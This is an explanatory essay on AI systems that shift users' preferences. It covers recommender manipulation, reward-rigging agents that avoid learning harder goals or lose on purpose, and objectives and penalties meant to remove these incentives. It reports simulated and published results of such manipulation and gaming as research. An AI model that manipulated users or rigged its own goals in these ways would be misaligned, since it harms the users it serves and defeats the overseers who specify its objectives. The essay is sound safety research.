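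This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because none of the published measurements could have detected one. Outsiders would need to know each system's exact reward and how far into the future the system counts it. They would also need results from randomized tests that followed people for months, including those who left. Averages wouldn't be enough, since the assistant that Williams and colleagues trained behaved badly with only 2% of its users. Companies probably have much of this information already, but they may not have a measure of what users want that is separate from what the system shows them, such as users' regular choices from the same random selection of songs or videos.

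Recent disclosures haven't filled the gap in public records of deployed systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still calls a 2018 paper on Facebook's Horizon the clearest public account of the infrastructure behind a live reinforcement learning system.

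## Objectives that remove or penalize influence

A developer can change a system's objective without first proving that the system manipulates anyone. Some proposed objectives remove any reward for changing people's preferences. Others still allow that reward, but give a larger one for recommendations that would also have suited people's earlier preferences. Nearly all of these objectives require an estimate of what people would have wanted without the system's influence, and many of their problems come from that estimate.

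### Scoring by earlier preferences

A recommender can raise its score by changing a user's opinions only if the changed opinions affect the score. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier version of Everitt and colleagues' work on causal diagrams, proposes removing that effect. Developers would train a model of the user's original opinions, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts instead of the user's actual clicks. The recommender could still change the user's opinions, but doing so would not raise its score. Everitt and colleagues note that it would still be rewarded for showing content that the user wants.

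The reader with mixed tastes in the earlier example clicks on half of everything and becomes a partisan after ten unwelcome items. With actual clicks as the reward, converting this reader yields 84 clicks over a hundred items instead of 50. If the reward were instead the clicks predicted by a model frozen at the start, conversion would score 48, with three clicks on the unwelcome items and 45 on the 90 partisan items that follow. The recommender would then do better to leave the reader alone, which would score 50.

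*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that whether this works depends on how the developers build the model. Suppose they use past data to predict a whole day's clicks from a user's morning profile and the day's posts. If angry posts in the morning used to make people click more in the afternoon, the model will learn that pattern. The recommender can then raise its predicted clicks by starting the day with angry posts, which is the kind of influence the design was meant to make worthless. To avoid this, the model has to predict every click from the user's original tastes, without the effects of earlier posts. Both versions have the same causal influence diagram, so the diagram alone can't show that a design is safe.

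Even a correctly built model leaves out harmful changes in preferences as well as those that would raise the system's score. In the earlier clickbait example, a trusting user gives 5 points for ordinary news and 8 for clickbait, but only 2 for anything after clickbait disillusions them. Under a model frozen while the user is still trusting, clickbait would score 8 points every time, or 80 over ten steps, compared with 50 for ordinary news. The recommender would therefore show only clickbait, and the actual user's points would total 26. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as one example of how an objective that scores items by the preferences people would have had without the system can still reward undesirable influence.

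### Leaving one path out of the reward

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn the frozen model into a more general method. They call part of a system's environment "delicate" if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. A user's political beliefs might qualify, since it may be unethical for a developer to rank them. Designers can easily specify a reward for other parts, such as the bandwidth a video uses, and the system can optimize those as usual.

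Suppose a recommender is deciding whether to show a video. Ordinary training counts everything that follows, including any later clicks that happen because the video changed the user's preferences. A path-specific objective counts the video's other effects but assumes that the user's preferences develop as they would have after some default action. Ordinary training selects the action *a* that maximizes the expected value of U(*a*, Z<sub>a</sub>), where U is the total reward and Z<sub>a</sub> is the value the delicate variable, here the user's preferences, takes after *a*. The path-specific objective uses U(*a*, Z<sub>d</sub>) instead, where *d* is the default action. The system has no incentive to control the user's preferences because its choice of action cannot affect Z<sub>d</sub>.

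Designers can estimate Z<sub>d</sub> by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how the variable usually develops, or by holding it at its present value, as in the frozen preference model. Farquhar and colleagues consider the first option the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.

No experiment can directly measure these quantities over more than one step, because it would have to observe a user who has seen the video and responds to it normally, except that their preferences are those of someone who never saw it. Developers therefore need a simulation or further assumptions about cause and effect. They must also decide which variables to protect.

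### Indifference to change

Having no incentive to change something differs from having an incentive to preserve it. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. Ordinary training teaches the agent to barge the person into the river and take the short way.

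When the person's position is protected, the agent calculates as if barging would leave the person on the path. The short way then looks useless, so the agent takes the long way. But if a random action by the agent knocks the person into the river, it takes the short way from then on, because it bases its next decision on the person's new position. It also has no reason to help the person out of the water.

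The same applies to tastes. Suppose a user takes up cycling because of a friend. A recommender with an incentive to preserve the user's tastes would have an incentive to hide cycling videos. A recommender with no incentive to preserve or change those tastes would not, and it would show the videos because the user now likes them, as long as its designers kept its starting point up to date.

Indifference is only safe if the system is unlikely to do harm by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "stable" if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. But if the posts that people find most interesting also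 happen to radicalize them, a recommender whose only objective is to interest people would radicalize them too.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users become more interested in whatever they see. They protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the site, since building loyalty through good service seemed legitimate. Population-based training still copied the most successful recommenders, but success now meant the clicks they would have received if users' interests had followed the baseline.

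Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Users' loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. The method removed the extra drift that came from the incentive. Interests still drifted because the simulation produces some drift whenever users see anything, even recommendations chosen at random.

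### Learning a goal without steering the answer

An assistant often has to learn what its user wants while it is already trying to score well, so it can raise its score by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem with the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 points if it is to become a banker and 1 point if it is to become a doctor, so a child who wants a high score hopes to hear "banker".

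| What the parents would say | What the child can do by choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Find out the answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, regardless of the other | Change the answer when they disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Pick the career | Riggable |

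Learning is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world, which the learner's actions can reveal but not alter. It is *unriggable* if the expected goal, meaning the average of the possible final goals weighted by their probabilities, is the same whichever policy the learner follows.

Unriggable learning can still go wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping sides. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

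Riggable learning leads to stranger behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother loses a point whatever the goal turns out to be. The child still asks her, because a banker would get 10 − 1 = 9 points and a doctor only 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simple agent on a version of the problem in which both parents would say doctor. The agent learned not to ask, because while it remained uncertain it could collect the banker's money and count half the reward. It scored 4.9 points by its own measure, but −0.1 by the answer its parents would have given.

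A system can steer what it learns about people's preferences without changing them. For example, an assistant might avoid asking Alice whether she still wants to eat well because her answer would give it a harder goal.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the agent's interference. A machine told to maximize whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now can write in an easy goal itself. If it must instead maximize the goal that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own, because doing so does not affect what would otherwise have been there. In their experiment, an agent built on this principle pursued the doctor's reward directly and scored 0.9.

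If a learning process is uninfluenceable, people have a harder time correcting the system. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. The designers of an uninfluenceable process therefore have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking people what they want. An assistant built this way could ignore a user who has genuinely changed their mind, if the assistant had any part in the change.

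### Why these fixes don't transfer directly to recommenders

Armstrong and colleagues' work is part of the research on reward tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most solutions from that research don't apply to user tampering. They classify user tampering as tampering with transitions, the rules by which one situation leads to the next.

This matters because several of the solutions assume "uninformativity", meaning that the true goal at one step doesn't affect the situation that the system observes at the next. In a recommender, the user's hidden interests take the place of the true goal, and they affect the clicks that the system observes. If developers removed all traces of those interests from the system's observations, it couldn't learn which recommendations work.

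Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that scoring by a frozen preference model could carry over in principle, since it doesn't need this assumption. But developers would need a detailed model of each user's tastes, and it would go out of date. If a user became interested in politics independently of the recommender, a recommender with an old model would keep showing them very little of it. Updating the model from the user's clicks would solve that problem, but the updated model would also include changes in taste that the recommender had caused. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that there is no "quick fix".

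Their argument is strongest against the usual design, in which the recommender has no explicit model of what users want, but it doesn't rule out building such a model. Farquhar and colleagues' method allows the protected variable to affect everything else, including clicks, as long as developers can simulate how that variable would have developed under the baseline. Applying the method therefore depends on whether anyone can learn enough about users' preferences to run that simulation.

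### Predicting how a recommender will change people

Carroll and colleagues tried to do this in their 2022 paper, using only records that a platform would already have. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect records of the lists of items that users saw and what they chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate users' current preferences from their history, and adjust it until those estimates predict their next choices well.
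3. Have a new recommender produce a list for a simulated user. Use the network to simulate a choice, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat.
4. Do this many times and average the results, to see where users' preferences would probably go.

A developer could therefore estimate a recommender's effect on preferences before any real user encounters it. Carroll and colleagues also trained one network to infer a user's initial preferences from later choices, and another to estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. These estimates let them compare the user's current preferences with the initial ones and with the user's "natural" preferences, which they approximate by simulating a recommender that shows items at random. They treat both alternatives as fairly safe.

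### The penalty

Carroll and colleagues represent preferences and items as vectors, which are lists of numbers. An item's value to a user is the dot product of the item's vector and the user's preference vector, found by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. In their experiments, every vector has length one and can be drawn as a direction on a circle, so an item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

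One measure of how far a recommender has shifted someone is the value of the chosen item under the user's present preferences minus its value under the reference preferences. This difference is large if people now choose items they would have disliked before. The penalized objective is engagement minus a fraction of this difference for each of two reference points, the user's initial preferences and their natural ones.

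If both fractions are one third, the objective simplifies to one third of the item's value under each of the three sets of preferences. The recommender can then simply maximize their sum:

value under present preferences + value under initial preferences + value under natural preferences

Carroll and colleagues used this equally weighted version. If both fractions were one half, the user's present preferences would cancel out, and the objective would not directly reward the recommender for satisfying them.

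Suppose a user's preference starts at 130 degrees and would naturally have moved to 110, but a recommender moves it to 270 and shows them an item at 270. The item matches their new preference exactly, so it scores 1 on engagement, but its total score is 1 − 0.77 − 0.94 = −0.71. If the recommender had left the preference at 130 and shown them an item at 130, the engagement score would also have been 1, but the total would have been 1 + 1 + 0.94 = 2.94.

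The highest possible total in this example is about 2.97, for a user at 120 degrees who gets an item at 120 degrees. So this objective rewards the recommender for keeping the user somewhere between their initial and natural preferences, whereas a path-specific objective would make it indifferent to the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, and they use a weighted sum to hedge between several reasonable definitions of value.

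### What the penalty achieved in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check estimates of real people's preferences against the truth. The users' initial preferences clustered around 130 degrees. Users near 80 degrees, and especially those near 270, chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected their future feeds to satisfy. With random recommendations, they mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning drove them to 270, and a myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the incentives in reinforcement learning would lead to manipulation.

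The table shows each recommender's total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories:

| Value of chosen items under | Myopic, no penalty | Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Myopic, with penalty | Reinforcement learning, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
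| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing items that they would on balance have disliked under either their initial or their natural preferences. With the penalty, they chose items that suited all three sets of preferences fairly well.

With the penalty, the reinforcement learner's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this a "slight expense", but few commercial platforms would agree. The loss looks smaller for a platform that currently uses a myopic recommender, because the penalized reinforcement learner scored only about 8% below the unpenalized myopic version.

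The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked, because the penalized recommender was trained to maximize exactly this sum. The paper's graphs also show preferences staying closer to their initial and natural courses, but the objective rewards that too. Stronger evidence that users were better off would come from a measure not used in training, such as whether they endorsed the change in their preferences after learning how it came about.

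These recommenders learned directly from the simulated users. On a real platform, the penalty would have to rely on the learned model of users, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on that model and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalty still worked. The penalized recommender scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the three measures, and the unpenalized one scored 6.40, −1.24 and −1.83.

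But the learned model overestimated the value of the items chosen by the unpenalized reinforcement learner, the recommender that manipulated people most effectively. Judged by users' initial preferences, the model's estimate was 1.28 and the true value was −0.08. Judged by their natural preferences, the estimate was 2.05 and the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the penalized recommender higher. A developer could therefore use such a model to compare two recommenders, but a positive score wouldn't be enough to show that either was safe.

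### Whether random recommendations are a natural baseline

Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is a user who can consider all the available content and has full control over how their preferences develop. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so random recommendations are a practical substitute. They take away the recommender's ability to steer, and a platform can show them to some consenting users and observe what happens.

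But users' interests also drifted under random recommendations in simulations by Jiang and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues. A random feed is also different from having no recommender. Without one, a person would look things up or ask friends, and might well spend the evening on something else.

A random feed also reflects whatever is in the catalogue. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, items were spread evenly in every direction, but on a real site, creators have spent years making what earlier recommenders promoted. If two thirds of a site's videos are outrage content, two thirds of a random feed will be too, and a growing taste for outrage would count as natural under the penalty.

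The inactive baseline from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper suits an assistant that can stay silent, but not a news feed. A platform could compute the penalty with several baselines and check whether its recommenders rank in the same order under each. If the order changed, the ranking would depend on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The method also needs a choice model, a rule for how people choose items given their preferences. Carroll and colleagues assume that people are more likely to choose items they value more, using a known formula that also accounts for how common each type of item is in the list. Without such an assumption, the same clicks could come from different preferences. Someone who always picks the top video may love that kind of video or may just pick whatever is on top. If the model is wrong about which is true, the penalty will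 apply when the user's tastes haven't changed, or fail to apply when they have.

Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable, for reasons similar to those behind Armstrong and Mindermann's result about preferences and rationality. They note that earlier simulations assumed much more, because they specified the whole process by which preferences change. When they gave their network a somewhat incorrect choice model, its estimates remained fairly good, but larger errors made them worse. Wrong models also predicted users' choices less well, so a developer could use those predictions to detect and correct errors. This method doesn't help if two models predict the same choices from different preferences.

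The simulated records were also unusually informative. In half of them, the recommender showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time, as the random baseline does, and picked lists at random the rest of the time. In the other half, it picked at random among many lists with different slants. A platform that has always tried to maximize engagement has little data on what users do when it doesn't, so it would have to extrapolate to estimate their natural preferences.

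Even a model that predicted users' choices perfectly would leave out part of what people want. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" explain what users choose at the moment and don't capture long-term preferences well. *Constructive Alignment* distinguishes four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A feed could weaken someone's commitment to finishing a degree without changing their taste in videos, and a penalty based on video choices would miss that change.

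### Change that the user would welcome

The penalty applies whether or not a change is good for the user. Suppose the person who started at 130 degrees comes to love chamber music, which moves their preference to 200 degrees, while their natural preference would have been 110. An item at 200 exactly matches what they now want but scores only 1 + 0.34 + 0 = 1.34. An item at 130, which they have largely outgrown, scores 0.34 + 1 + 0.94 = 2.28. The recommender therefore scores higher if it can get them to choose the music they used to like.

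Carroll and colleagues knew that their list of safe changes was incomplete and that the penalty would discourage some harmless recommenders. In 2024, they added that judging a system by people's natural preferences means giving up on it helping people improve on those preferences. This is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users often come because they want to change. Scoring by initial preferences has the same drawback and can also lock in whatever a person wanted when the scoring began.

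Developers could instead forbid influence altogether. Carroll and colleagues examine a version in which the system may maximize people's satisfaction only if their preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

Limiting influence would be less drastic. *Constructive Alignment* proposes comparing people's preferences with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and limiting both the total difference and how much the system can add at each step. Each limit covers a gap in the other. A system limited only to one degree of change a day could turn someone around completely in six months, while one limited only to 30 degrees overall could make the whole change in one evening. The limits would still let someone discover chamber music, but they would also allow an equally large change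 for the worse, and someone would have to choose their size.

### Penalties for language models

Developers of chat assistants can penalize what the assistant writes more easily than its effects on the user. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) includes a penalty for sycophancy in a language model's reward. Its test compares ratings of the same content when the user says they like it and when they say they dislike it. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between these ratings, although some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained. The penalty discourages one way of winning approval, but it doesn't measure whether users change. An assistant that disagreed with users and gradually changed their minds could avoid it entirely.

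Uesato and colleagues proposed another approach, "decoupled approval", in 2020. The system takes one action, but its reward comes from a person's judgment of a different action it could have taken. If the action it takes distorts the person's judgment, the distortion affects the other action's score, so on average the system gains nothing from it. This would suit an agent that might interfere with its supervisor while it works. It helps less with a flattering answer, because the person has to read the answer to judge it, and reading it influences them.

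To apply Carroll and colleagues' penalty to Alice's assistant, developers would need to estimate how Alice, on the day she first asked for help, would have rated tonight's reply. They could give another language model her early conversations and have it rate the reply as she would have then. That model would probably give a low rating to a reply that went along with her order for fast food. But it might miss gentler steering, as the model that filtered Williams and colleagues' training data did.

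A natural baseline would be harder to find. Developers couldn't learn how Alice's wishes would have developed on their own from an assistant that wrote random words. They could use people who have no assistant as the baseline, but those people may be getting advice from friends, doctors or search engines. A randomized trial could measure how such people's wishes change on average, but developers would still have to estimate what Alice herself would have come to want.

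## Which version of a person should count

Penalties on influence also discourage the changes that people seek from teaching, therapy and honest argument. To allow these changes while discouraging others, a designer has to decide whose judgment of a change counts. It could be the person before the change, the person after it, or a hypothetical wiser version of them.

### Why the scores can't settle it

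Carroll and colleagues give two examples with identical scores. In one, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, Diana's AI trainer nudges her to exercise. Many people would side with Bob as he was before he changed, but with Diana as she is after exercising. A rule that uses only the scores and how actions change them has to lead a system to behave the same way in both cases. If those intuitions are right, the rule will be wrong in one of them.

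One might object that the model must be incomplete, since correct scores would reflect any moral difference between the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on this. But developers have to get the scores by asking or watching people, and Bob and Diana could easily give the same answers.

People in the model also have no direct way to judge a change in their own state of mind, because they can score only what a system does at each step. Franklin and colleagues argue that an ethics of preference change needs to take such judgments into account, and they distinguish two kinds. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, which is a preference about what to prefer (a "meta-preference"). The smoker may also object to losing the craving through subliminal messages, which is a preference about how preferences should change.

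### Letting one version do the scoring

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Under *initial reward*, the system scores every step by the person's preferences at the start, so it seems to gain nothing by changing the person later. Under *natural-shifts reward*, it scores each step by the preferences the person might have had by then without the system, weighted by how likely each was. This allows people to mature on their own.

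An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit is a counterexample to both. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

Under initial reward, the assistant's best policy is to get Derek writing and keep him at it, because the ambitious Derek values that life. Once Derek is living it, he scores it at −10 at every step. Serving his original preferences therefore requires turning him into someone who no longer has them. Carroll and colleagues point out that the assistant's best policy would stay the same however unhappy the later Derek was. Natural-shifts reward gives the same result because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant is still scored by his ambitious preferences.

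*Privileged reward* lets the designer choose one version of the person and score everything by that version's preferences. This works if the designer chooses well, but no simple rule about timing identifies the right version. It seems to be the earlier one for Bob and the later one for Derek.

Some philosophers and AI researchers would choose an idealized version instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004), for instance, appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can collect ratings from an idealized person. Franklin and colleagues add that people can disagree about what counts as ideal. Many accounts assume calm reflection with full information, but some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional parts of their lives.

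### How a preference gets locked in

Initial reward can also trap people in the preferences they started with. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn what he wants. The system's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stops wanting them, the system shows him more, which makes him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, although he would eventually have questioned them.

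This does not conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives, which make a system indifferent to changes in its users. Initial reward excludes only how a changed person would score outcomes, so what that person does later still affects the system's reward.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of *Overcooked*, a game in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person at first enjoys only delivering plates, but comes to enjoy any task they do. A robot that scores by the person's original tastes has a reason to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help the team, because a person who learns to like handling onions will spend less time delivering plates.

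Learning people's preferences again from time to time can help prevent lock-in when the changed person objects, but not when the system has turned them into a supporter of what it does. If the assistant scores by Derek's current preferences each time it makes a decision, it stops pushing him as soon as he dislikes being a poet. Relearning doesn't help with Bob, who tells the developers after his conversion that he wants more conspiracy theories.

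A system can also prevent change without acting on anyone's preferences. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that alignment has to avoid both causing illegitimate changes in values and obstructing legitimate ones. Elsewhere Ammann gives the example of software that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria. The software filters out the unusual applicants who might have shown the firm that it wanted something else.

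### Giving every version a veto

Another of the eight objectives, *constrained real-time reward*, maximizes momentary satisfaction but bans influence altogether. The ban seems to make momentary satisfaction a safe goal, because the system can't raise it by changing anyone. But the ban also covers beliefs, so a tutor under this rule couldn't correct a pupil's mistake if the correction affected how the pupil judged anything.

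Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if every version of the person accepts it. For each version, meaning each state of mind the person could reach, the system adds up the scores that version would give to everything a policy does. Each total must be at least as high as the one the same version would give to inaction. If several policies pass, the system chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

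One example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI could talk Taylor into either, and Taylor would then prefer whichever career resulted, so no policy is best for every version of Taylor. But every version agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the rule allows the AI to encourage either career, which a ban on influence would prevent.

The rule resembles a condition in game theory that nobody should be worse off for taking part in a deal. Each version of Bob compares two totals of his own, so the rule doesn't require comparing one version's points with another's, as real-time reward does.

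However, giving every version of a person a veto often means that nothing happens. Diana doesn't want a nudge while she is tired, so the trainer has to leave her on the couch. The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who might exist only if the system manipulated them. Suppose Bob has not become a conspiracy theorist and would gladly take a course on checking sources. If the conspiracy theorist he could become would not want him to take it, the rule forbids the system from offering it, even if Bob never becomes that person.

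The table compares the best policies for five objectives when the system has enough steps for influence to pay.

| Objective | Bob, before any conversion | Derek, the would-be poet | A trusting news reader | Diana, while tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows clickbait only at the last step | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
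| Natural-shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news | Leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows ordinary news | Leaves her alone |

The last two rows avoid every obvious harm, but they do so by choosing inaction each time (for the reader, inaction means ordinary news). *Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction, and that avoiding this requires further assumptions about which changes are improvements. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if no action passes, developers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to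 do it.

### Weighing one self against another

A less strict approach gives some versions of a person more weight than others. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing a decision that will change them should take a weighted average of what their different selves value.

With equal weights, Bob's two versions give inaction an average of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 points per step and conspiracy theories an average of (−100 + 100) / 2 = 0, so the system should convert him. Leaving him alone scores higher only if the natural Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. Diana's numbers are the same, so the trainer should leave her alone only if her tired self gets more than about 65%. A designer who wants to protect Bob and help Diana has to weight their earlier selves differently, but the scores give no reason to do so.

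Carroll and colleagues see Pettigrew's theory as significant progress, but they question how anyone would choose the weights and warn that changing them at each decision could produce inconsistent plans. They also suspect double counting, because the natural Bob may already have considered how much his happiness as a conspiracy theorist should matter when he gives conspiracy theories −100. Pettigrew partly answers this by separating what someone values at one time from their overall judgment, which also gives weight to other times. A developer would then need to know which of the two a user's thumbs up expresses.

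It is unclear whether a past self should get any weight. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks whether having wanted to be a poet when young gives someone a reason to write poems after the desire has gone. Many people would say no, but if past desires don't count because the person doesn't have them now, it is hard to explain why future desires should. Under the "present-aim theory", which Parfit also discusses, people should act on the aims they have now. A designer who applied this theory would serve the user's current wishes and update as they change, which is roughly initial reward with constant retraining.

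The main objection to this approach is the case of the converted Bob, because the system produced his present aims. Parfit also describes a critical form of the theory, in which some aims are irrational and provide no reason to act. This form might exclude Bob's new aims, but someone has to decide which aims are irrational, and a company that runs a recommender is a poor choice to do that.

Other past wishes are meant to bind the future self. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. Alice does something similar when she tells her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. She can't make commitments if the assistant always follows her latest wish, but she also can't change her mind if it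 never does. The assistant's designers could ask her at the start how she wants to be able to cancel the arrangement, perhaps with a week's delay.

L. A. Paul is more doubtful about what people can decide in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like, and that becoming a parent may change the values by which they would judge it. She thinks reports from people who have made the same choice don't solve the problem, because they don't show what the experience would be like for oneself. This gives designers a reason not to treat a user's agreement at sign-up as informed consent to whatever the user later becomes. Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover that new life, and an assistant could ask users whether they do before it starts to change their preferences.

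### Judging how the change came about

Another approach is to examine how a person changed from one version to the next, rather than the versions themselves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster studies "adaptive preferences", which people unintentionally adjust to what they can get, as the fox does when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. This suggests a test for recommenders. If a video site stops showing long documentaries and its users stop wanting them, the site can offer the documentaries again and see whether the interest returns.

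Critics of this idea point out that adapting is often sensible. Someone who loses their hearing may be better off if they come to care less about music and more about painting. Elster responds by distinguishing adaptation that happens without a person noticing from deliberate work on one's own character. A designer can also ask who imposed the limit, since adjusting to deafness is different from adjusting to a company's choice of what to show.

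Ammann's test is self-determination, or how far the person directs the change and can slow, stop or redirect it. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, so the taste can't explain why only the second case seems wrong. Ammann treats a third person, who became obsessed with jazz through videos that a recommender system suggested, as a mixed case. That person didn't set out to change, and the system may have encouraged compulsive viewing, but nobody coerced them.

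Some good changes, such as becoming a parent, can't be stopped halfway. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean missing a beneficial change, but thinks abandoning the requirement risks much worse outcomes. A designer could soften the rule by asking for the user's explicit agreement before any stage they can't leave.

Franklin and colleagues describe two related tests. Ben Colburn argues that hidden influence undermines autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. Cass Sunstein calls an attempt to change behaviour manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Both tests count against subliminal messages, but if applied strictly, they would also count against many ordinary influences. Few people can explain why they like the food they grew up with, and they didn't reason their way into liking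 it. For preferences about music or food, a workable test might require only that the system be honest about what it is doing and easy to resist. Political or moral values would justify a stricter test.

Applying these tests requires knowing why someone changed, which can't be learned from ratings alone. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's answers shift over time, which moral preferences an AI should follow depends on what caused the shift. If people's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, developers can give those answers more weight. If the answers vary at random, developers need training methods that tolerate noise. If people have stopped considering all the information, their earlier answers may be the better guide.

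### Endorsement before, after or both

Tests of the outcome depend on whether the person approves of the change, so they must specify when that approval counts. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. In 2022 Pettigrew objected that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, and proposed that people should agree both before and after the nudge. Carroll and colleagues say their unanimity rule generalizes Pettigrew's test to many steps and many possible selves.

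Requiring people to agree both before and after their preferences change would protect Alice, who would have been horrified at the start by what later satisfied her. It seems to fail Diana if "before" means while she is on the couch and doesn't want a nudge, but "before" could also mean the day she installed the trainer, when she presumably did want to be nudged. Asking for agreement when someone sets up a system, instead of at each moment of temptation, would allow much of what people want from trainers, tutors and therapists, and would rule out a system that pushes people towards goals they never chose.

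Recent proposals combine outcome and process. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which aims to align AI together with the institutions around it, calls for models of value that capture how people's values change through growth, reflection and deliberation. *Constructive Alignment* criticizes that proposal for describing a good result without a mechanism for training systems to achieve it. Its own rules limit what a system may do while pursuing a person's well-being. Besides the limits on the size and speed of influence, one rule caps how dissatisfied the person may be, looking back at the end, compared with readily available alternatives. Another forbids the system from making the factual beliefs that shape people's preferences less accurate on average.

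Together, these rules handle the earlier examples better than any single objective in the table. The converted Bob approves of his conversion, but conspiracy theories would presumably make his beliefs less accurate, so the system can't use them. Derek has no false beliefs, but he regrets becoming a poet. Diana is glad the trainer nudged her, and the nudge didn't deceive her, so the trainer may continue as long as she doesn't change too much or too fast.

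Alice is harder to protect. An assistant could steer conversations away from her health and help her enjoy every meal without telling her anything false, and in the end she would approve. Only the limits on influence could then rule this out, and they depend on the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* doesn't specify the baseline, but suggests that for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. It also warns that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. Adding Pettigrew's requirement of agreement beforehand would rule out the assistant's behavior, because Alice said on the first day what she didn't want.

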